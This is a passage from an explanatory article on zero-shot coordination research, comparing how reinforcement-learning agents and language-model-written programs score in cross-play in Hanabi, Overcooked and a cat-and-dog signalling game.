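The programs did less well in Hanabi, where a player has to draw conclusions from a long series of hints, so the researchers combined the two approaches. They trained a recurrent network with high-entropy PPO and penalized it for assigning a low probability to the action chosen by a coding agent's program. The program followed a set of conventions that human players use, and the coding agent had received these conventions as text. The table includes results with bots trained on human games and with a bot that players wrote to follow the same conventions.

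| Agents | SP | XP | With bots trained on human games | With convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with low entropy | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 program, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
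| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy raised XP by almost nine points but didn't improve play with either kind of bot. The separate runs had converged on a strategy that fits poorly with human conventions. Off-belief agents did well with the bots trained on human games and badly with the convention bot. Only the guided network scored above 20 in every column, but it had an advantage because it had learned the conventions that the convention bot follows.

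The language models' training data may also have included information about these games. Chirra and colleagues tested for this by asking the models about the OvercookedV2 kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six, yet its programs had higher XP scores than every earlier method. Programs from separate runs were also compatible in two new kitchens that the researchers designed. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the results, although general knowledge shared by the models may still have helped.

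Shared knowledge doesn't always lead to agreement. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small coordination games. In the cat and dog game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cats, while GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog. Each model's written reasoning presented its own choice as the natural one. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was another copy of itself, it revealed the animal in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In that setting it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information.

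Models that wrote programs for these games also made incompatible choices. Some put the options in order and paired "cat" with "on", while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Even a shared rule such as alphabetical order can fail if the agents read the instructions in different languages, because in German the word for dog comes before the word for cat.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Hayler and colleagues mostly used older models, and their coding agents wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that consistently high XP scores required repeated testing and revision. In Overcooked, a cook can notice that a partner hasn't understood and try something else, while Alice gets only one move in the cat and dog game. Newer models aren't reliably better at the cat and dog game, since GPT-5.6 Sol revealed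 the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues also gave all models the same short set of principles, which were to avoid any signal that could be replaced with an equivalent one and any division of roles that could equally be swapped. Models that chose their own moves then consistently revealed the animal. Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games, and GPT-5.2 in five. The principles had less effect on models that wrote programs, narrowing the gap between SP and XP in only two games.

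The principles made some models too cautious, so they kept choosing the safe option even in games with enough rounds to establish a convention. Hayler and colleagues expect off-belief learning with a random π₀ to have the same weakness. An agent trained this way treats its partner's earlier moves as random, so it would ignore a convention the two players had just established.
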